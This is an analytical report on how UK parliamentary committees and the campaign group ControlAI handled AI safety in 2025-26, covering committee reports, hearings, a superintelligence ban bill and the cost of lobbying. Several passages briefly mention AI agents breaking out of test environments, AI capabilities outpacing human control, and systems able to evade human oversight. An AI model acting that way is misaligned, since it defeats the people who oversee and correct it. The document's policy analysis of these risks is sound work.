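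The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed the first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. The government cannot insist on seeing a model, require evidence that it is safe before release, make companies report incidents, or stop a dangerous system from being deployed. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and the controls on how developers train, contain and use models internally are too weak. The UK has also not defined which risks are acceptable. The other three gaps concern models that cannot be recalled once released, compensation for people harmed by AI, and protection for whistleblowers.

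To fill these gaps, the committee wanted new laws aimed at known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. This went well beyond CLTR's suggestion that cross-cutting regulation "may be needed" as AI advanced. The science committee had concluded in 2023 that people should not think of AI as creating machines "capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Three years later, the business committee listed AI agents breaking out of their test environments among recent incidents that had damaged trust in AI. Such incidents probably did more than any submission to change what MPs were willing to recommend.

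One of the ten gaps had already come up in the earlier inquiry. In 2024 the science committee, relying on a Politico article, was worried that companies were not letting AISI test models before release, and asked ministers to name any that refused. In 2026 AISI still depended on the companies' cooperation, and the business committee wanted it to have a legal power of access.

### What speed does to access

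The first inquiry took ten months to produce an interim report, and the second took five weeks to produce a report with full recommendations. Five weeks is hardly enough time for a committee to advertise for evidence, wait for replies and have staff analyse a hundred documents, so it relies on witnesses from earlier hearings, organisations it can summon by letter, and its own researchers. The day before the October hearing, the House of Commons Library published a briefing for MPs, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). It linked to a position paper from the Lloyd's Register Foundation as a source on the disagreements over how serious the risks are, so published research could still reach members without a call for evidence.

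The former employees are a reason to doubt that a fast inquiry favours only insiders. Nothing suggests that the committee had long known them. They had first-hand knowledge of companies in the news and were willing to speak publicly. An AI safety organisation can rarely offer that, although it might introduce a committee to someone who can.

*Guardrails for growth* lists some published written evidence, even though there was no general call for it. The list fits on one page, while the science committee's had 112 entries. An organisation that wanted to be on the shorter list needed to have its text ready, and probably needed to know the committee's staff or members.

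The open call was fairer, but by the time the committee had worked through the evidence, the government had published a white paper, held a summit and ruled out a bill. Contributors who wrote in November 2022 were also describing a field that ChatGPT was about to change. The 2026 committee published while ministers were still deciding what to do, so its recommendations had a better chance of being useful. The targeted calls may prove a reasonable compromise, since anyone can answer them and the committee asks about something it has yet to decide. But small organisations will have to keep checking the inquiry's page to avoid missing one.

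### The Prime Minister's four principles

Twelve days after the committee published its report, Andy Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, where Byrne sits as a committee chair. Byrne asked how the government would respond to AI companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham read from a letter he had received from AISI the day before. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The transcript is in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

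Burnham then set out four principles. Humans must stay in control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies. And AI should be a force for good, which for Burnham included keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

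Byrne told Burnham that the Prime Minister's principles "echo a lot of the principles" in the committee's report. The two sets are similar, especially on incident reporting and independent checks. But Burnham credited his to AISI, conversations with the leading companies and talks with other leaders. AISI and the companies had also given evidence to Byrne's committee in October, so the two sets may be similar because they drew on the same people. Burnham had already said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The committee may have affected the wording or timing of his principles, but the transcript shows only that Byrne made him explain himself in public.

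Burnham did not commit to the AI legislation the committee wanted. *Guardrails for growth* mainly covers what the UK should do at home in the short and medium term. Burnham, however, indicated that countries should agree common principles before the UK passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The human rights committee had also called for such a law in September. Burnham hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner. He conceded that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, does not fully deal with the problem. There is no timetable for an AI bill. The government's formal reply to the committee should arrive by about 18 January 2027 and will show whether ministers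 accept any of the domestic measures in the meantime.

### The call for evidence on a global convention

The committee published its first targeted call alongside the report, seeking evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency in 2027. The exact questions and the deadline are on the page for the inquiry, "AI adoption, safety and governance".

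This call is a better opportunity than the one CLTR answered in 2022. The subject is narrow, and the Prime Minister has committed to seeking an agreement but has not settled what it will contain. AISI is due to publish technical proposals before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so an early submission could give MPs something to compare them with. The committee has also said it will test what governments and companies tell it against independent evidence, which safety researchers are well placed to provide.

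Evidence that only expresses general support for international cooperation would add little, because the committee and the government already agree on it. The harder problem is getting the necessary countries to take part. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the UK can lead on safeguards against losing control of AI but needs the United States and China on board. The committee points out that companies in those two countries develop most of the leading models and are outside the reach of UK law. An organisation that knows what the two governments might sign, or how to verify their compliance, could offer evidence that few other contributors can.

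## The human rights committee's inquiry and ControlAI's direct briefings, 2025–26

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which examines human rights issues across the whole of government, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025 and reported in September 2026. During much of that time ControlAI, a campaign group that was missing from the Lords inquiry, was meeting parliamentarians individually and asking them to sign a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field. By September 2026 the committee and ControlAI both wanted to ban some very powerful systems, and Alex Sobel MP was both the committee's chair and the sponsor of ControlAI's bill.

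### Who gave evidence

The Joint Committee on Human Rights accepted submissions from 25 July to 5 September 2025, according to ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025). The committee asked how AI affects human rights, whether existing law is good enough and what should change. Computer Weekly reported that the inquiry focused particularly on privacy and data, discrimination and bias, and remedies for people whose rights AI violates. The committee received over 70 pieces of written evidence and held ten oral evidence sessions.

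Most of the submissions that their authors have publicised came from digital rights organisations and universities. WITNESS (2025), which works with human rights defenders and frontline journalists, wrote about synthetic media. Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence*, drew on their research into AI in criminal justice. ECNL urged the government to speed up ratification, evidently of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the UK has signed but not ratified. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry* (2025) argued for basing AI rules on international human rights law. Handley Gill, a private company, answered the committee's questions in order.

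None of these contributors works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI. A search found no written evidence from ControlAI, though the group may have submitted some without publicising it.

AI safety had more of a presence at the hearings. In January 2026 the committee heard from Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer ways of building AI (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The other witnesses included Amnesty International UK, Big Brother Watch, the Law Society, three regulators, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave evidence last, on 25 February. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, sat in on that session (Joint Committee on Human Rights).

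The committee's specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor in the law and computer science schools at the University of Birmingham. The Lords committee had chosen a computer scientist as its adviser. Yeung's background in law and ethics suited an inquiry that was mostly about whether existing law protects people.

### Two submissions and where they led

Responsible AI UK, a research programme, sent the Joint Committee on Human Rights a submission with eight authors, which the committee published as RAI0049. One of the submission's main points was that officials should be cautious about using AI to assess the age of young asylum seekers. Sarah Kiden, one of the eight, gave oral evidence "based on this response" on 29 October 2025, according to *RAi UK Submission in response to the Call for Evidence* (Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2025).

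Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, was also invited to give oral evidence, and *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* lists the invitation as a result of the group's written submission. The group had told the committee that AI encourages organisations to process vast amounts of personal data, and that AI should have to comply with human rights law like any other technology.

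Either submission's influence on the report is harder to trace. The committee concentrated on privacy, equality and the right to an effective remedy, but it had named almost the same three subjects when it launched the inquiry, so Privacy International was supplying material for a chapter that the committee probably already intended to write. Other matches are just as loose, because several contributors could have raised each point. The committee's summary mentions sexualised deepfakes, which fall within WITNESS's subject, and the profiling of prisoners, which is close to the Northumbria researchers' work. The committee also wants a new law to give full effect to the Council of Europe convention, as ECNL would have hoped. It took its opening definition of AI from the House of Commons Library, not from a submission.

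### Extinction risk as a human rights question

The session of 17 December 2025 is the best evidence of how the committee treated arguments about extinction. The committee heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence, and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who studies AI in work and education. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) records the exchanges in a transcript that neither the members nor the witnesses had corrected.

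Lord Alton, then the chair, was already receptive. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (Alton, 2025), he had presented warnings from Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton as context for the whole inquiry. He opened the December session with Hawking's prediction that AI would redesign itself and leave humans behind.

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, connected the subject to the committee's remit by calling the right to life the most fundamental human right. By his account, his question was prompted by an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing against superintelligence, which had just arrived in the post. He had read only the introduction. Posting a book to a member is an even easier way to reach a committee than submitting written evidence. Swayne asked the witnesses how concerned they were about superintelligence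 on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven. Mollick said four or five, but told members not to let that stop them listening to "the 11s".

Yampolskiy asked the committee to recommend declaring uncontrolled superintelligence a national security threat and banning its development in the UK. When Lord Murray asked how anyone could stop it, Yampolskiy said no single tool would. He suggested appealing to the companies' self-interest, steering them towards AI for specific problems, and using the range of a model's training data to distinguish that work from superintelligence research. He conceded that this would "at best" delay the problem. Mollick wanted a fast-moving body that stayed close to the newest models, and public investment in a few beneficial uses such as tutoring.

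Nobody at the session developed the legal side of Swayne's question. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to refrain from killing and to take reasonable steps to protect life. A safety organisation could have submitted written evidence on what the duty to protect life might require of a government whose own advisers warn about losing control of AI. This would have given the committee a legal argument to consider alongside Yampolskiy's forecast.

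The committee nevertheless went some way towards what Yampolskiy wanted. It recommended banning certain uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques and inferring people's emotions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee said the ban should also cover the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including "the capacity to evade effective human ...". The committee justified the ban by citing the seriousness of the risks to human rights. The exact list of prohibited practices would follow a public consultation.

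That differs sharply from the view of the Lords committee of 2024, which had called concerns about existential risk exaggerated. But the human rights committee did little to publicise its position. Its summary says only that the government should ban "the most dangerous uses of AI", and its press notice, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), leaves superintelligence out of its examples. The right to life was also not among the three rights the committee concentrated on. The committee included extinction risk in the report as an extreme case of a human rights harm, but put most of its effort into harms that people in the UK already suffer.

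### The recommendations and the overdue reply

The report has 233 paragraphs and makes 20 formal recommendations. The committee's main demand is a dedicated AI bill that sorts systems by risk. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, and everyone in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights. The committee thinks large developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their models. It also wants a single independent regulator, set up by law, with the power to punish wrongdoing.

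Much of this would be familiar to an AI safety organisation. The committee complained that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that AISI relies on companies' cooperation, as the business committee did two months later. The human rights committee reached these conclusions mainly from evidence about discrimination, privacy and people's inability to challenge decisions, so its remit affected its arguments more than its choice of remedies.

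The two camps disagree about how broad a law should be. At the hearing on 29 October, where the Ada Lovelace Institute's Michael Birtwistle was a witness, the committee heard that the government's promised bill was meant for "tomorrow's models, not today's". UK Parliament's transcript records the objection that so narrow a bill would do little about systems already in use, such as ChatGPT. Many safety campaigners would be happy with a law that covered only the most powerful models. The committee avoided the choice by asking for one bill to cover both these models and systems already in use, but this bigger request is easier for a government to put off.

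The government had not published its reply by 17 November 2026, three days after the deadline. Privacy International and other organisations wrote to the Prime Minister to complain, and at the end of the month Privacy International's website still said the deadline had passed "with no commitments". The organisations that submitted evidence in the summer of 2025 were therefore still waiting for a first official answer about 15 months later.

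### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI says it had no contacts among UK parliamentarians when it began approaching them in December 2024. The fullest description of the campaign is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, who declare a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. Their figures for the campaign also come from ControlAI.

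ControlAI's staff write to a politician, meet them in person or online to explain the risk of extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement. They then encourage signatories to speak out and to act in Parliament. ControlAI reported more than 160 meetings and 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

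About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who were not already supporters agreed to sign after a meeting. If every meeting had been with a different uncommitted politician, 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures at that rate. Many of the 125 therefore probably signed by email or had made up their minds beforehand. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to the roughly 10,000 emails that ControlAI's UK subscribers sent to politicians.

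The statement notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company bosses have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It welcomes specialised AI but says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. It does not ask for a ban, although ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* now calls for one. A Labour MP could sign the statement without asking for anything beyond the party's manifesto, so the 125 signatures are not evidence of support for a ban.

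Some signatories and other supporters also took up the issue in Parliament. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a Lords debate on controlling advanced AI on 8 January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for help with the speech, according to the text on Westminster Brief. Peers debated an international moratorium on superintelligence three weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In March a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had drafted with ControlAI's input. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require them to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. Swayne was among the 11 co-sponsors. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May.

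The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI has gained about 70 Westminster signatories a year. But campaigns ask for different things, and a fast campaign does not necessarily succeed. Friends of the Earth collected 412 MPs' signatures on a motion that committed them to very little, and its campaign ended with the Climate Change Act, while ControlAI has not yet changed the law.

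ControlAI has also concentrated on politicians outside the government. The assessment counted 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers are easier to meet, but like select committees, they can mostly only put pressure on ministers.

### What a signature costs

About three of ControlAI's staff spent sixteen months lobbying UK parliamentarians. That is 48 staff-months, or roughly 1,000 working days, which comes to about 8 days per signatory, or about 11 if only Westminster signatories are counted. These figures leave out managers, communications staff and the mailing list. Counting all of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees would give 24 to 40 days per signatory, which is too high because many of them worked on other countries or on the media.

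There is no documented figure for how long a submission takes to prepare. A reasonable estimate is five working days for an organisation that has already finished the research: three to write the text and fit it to the committee's questions, and two for colleagues to check it. A submission with eight authors, like Responsible AI UK's, would probably take longer.

Most submissions are never cited, though. The final report of the Commons science committee's AI governance inquiry cited ten of the 112 submissions the committee published. At that rate, an organisation would need to write about eleven submissions to expect one citation.

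| Outcome | Working days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | about 8 | ControlAI's figures, UK policy staff only |
| One Westminster signature | about 11 | the same, without the devolved legislatures |
| One submission | about 5 | estimate, research already finished |
| One cited submission | about 56 | estimate, using the science committee's citation rate |

The last figure is crude, because the odds depend on who is writing and how narrow the subject is. It also leaves out invitations to give oral evidence, which both Responsible AI UK and Privacy International received. Still, it makes written evidence look less worthwhile than the effort of writing one document would suggest.

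Signatures and citations also have different uses. A signature shows one politician's public support for a text that the campaign wrote. That politician may later propose an amendment, lobby a minister, do nothing or lose their seat, and the government doesn't have to reply to a list of signatures. When a committee cites evidence, it uses a fact or an argument in words that it chooses. This commits no member to the contributor's cause, but if the citation supports a recommendation, the government is supposed to respond. Signatures are therefore more useful to an organisation that needs a sponsor for a bill, while one that wants MPs to understand how to test a model for dangerous abilities is better served by submitting written evidence.

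### Alex Sobel and the superintelligence bill

Sobel was active in both the inquiry and ControlAI's campaign, so the order of events matters.

| Date | The committee | Sobel and ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Sobel attends a hearing as an ordinary member | |
| 17 December 2025 | Yampolskiy gives evidence; Sobel is not listed as present for that panel | |
| 25 February 2026 | Lord Alton is still chair when the minister appears | |
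| 18 March 2026 | | MPs table the emergency shutdown amendment |
| 8 September 2026 | | Sobel introduces the superintelligence bill |
| 9 September 2026 | Members agree the report, with Alton chairing the meeting | |
| 11 September 2026 | | More than 70 MPs and peers ask the Prime Minister to back the bill |
| 14 September 2026 | The committee publishes the report, with Sobel as chair | |

ControlAI drafted the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The bill and the committee's recommendation are similar and appeared within a week of each other, but that doesn't show that either led to the other. Committee staff normally prepare a draft report well before the final meeting, so a bill introduced the day before is unlikely to have prompted the passage on superintelligence. Sobel could have argued for a ban in private at any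 time, but so could Swayne or Alton, and Yampolskiy had publicly asked for one nine months earlier. Sobel had worked with ControlAI on the March amendment, long before the committee reported.

The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in the UK. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. MLex points out that bills without government support rarely pass and that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

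The bill did attract attention. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories of the 11 September letter included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use the UK's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Burnham has since taken up the idea of an agreement on AI safety at the G20, but not one that bans superintelligence.

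The government rejected the ban within days, saying that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November, the day before the government's reply to the human rights committee was due.
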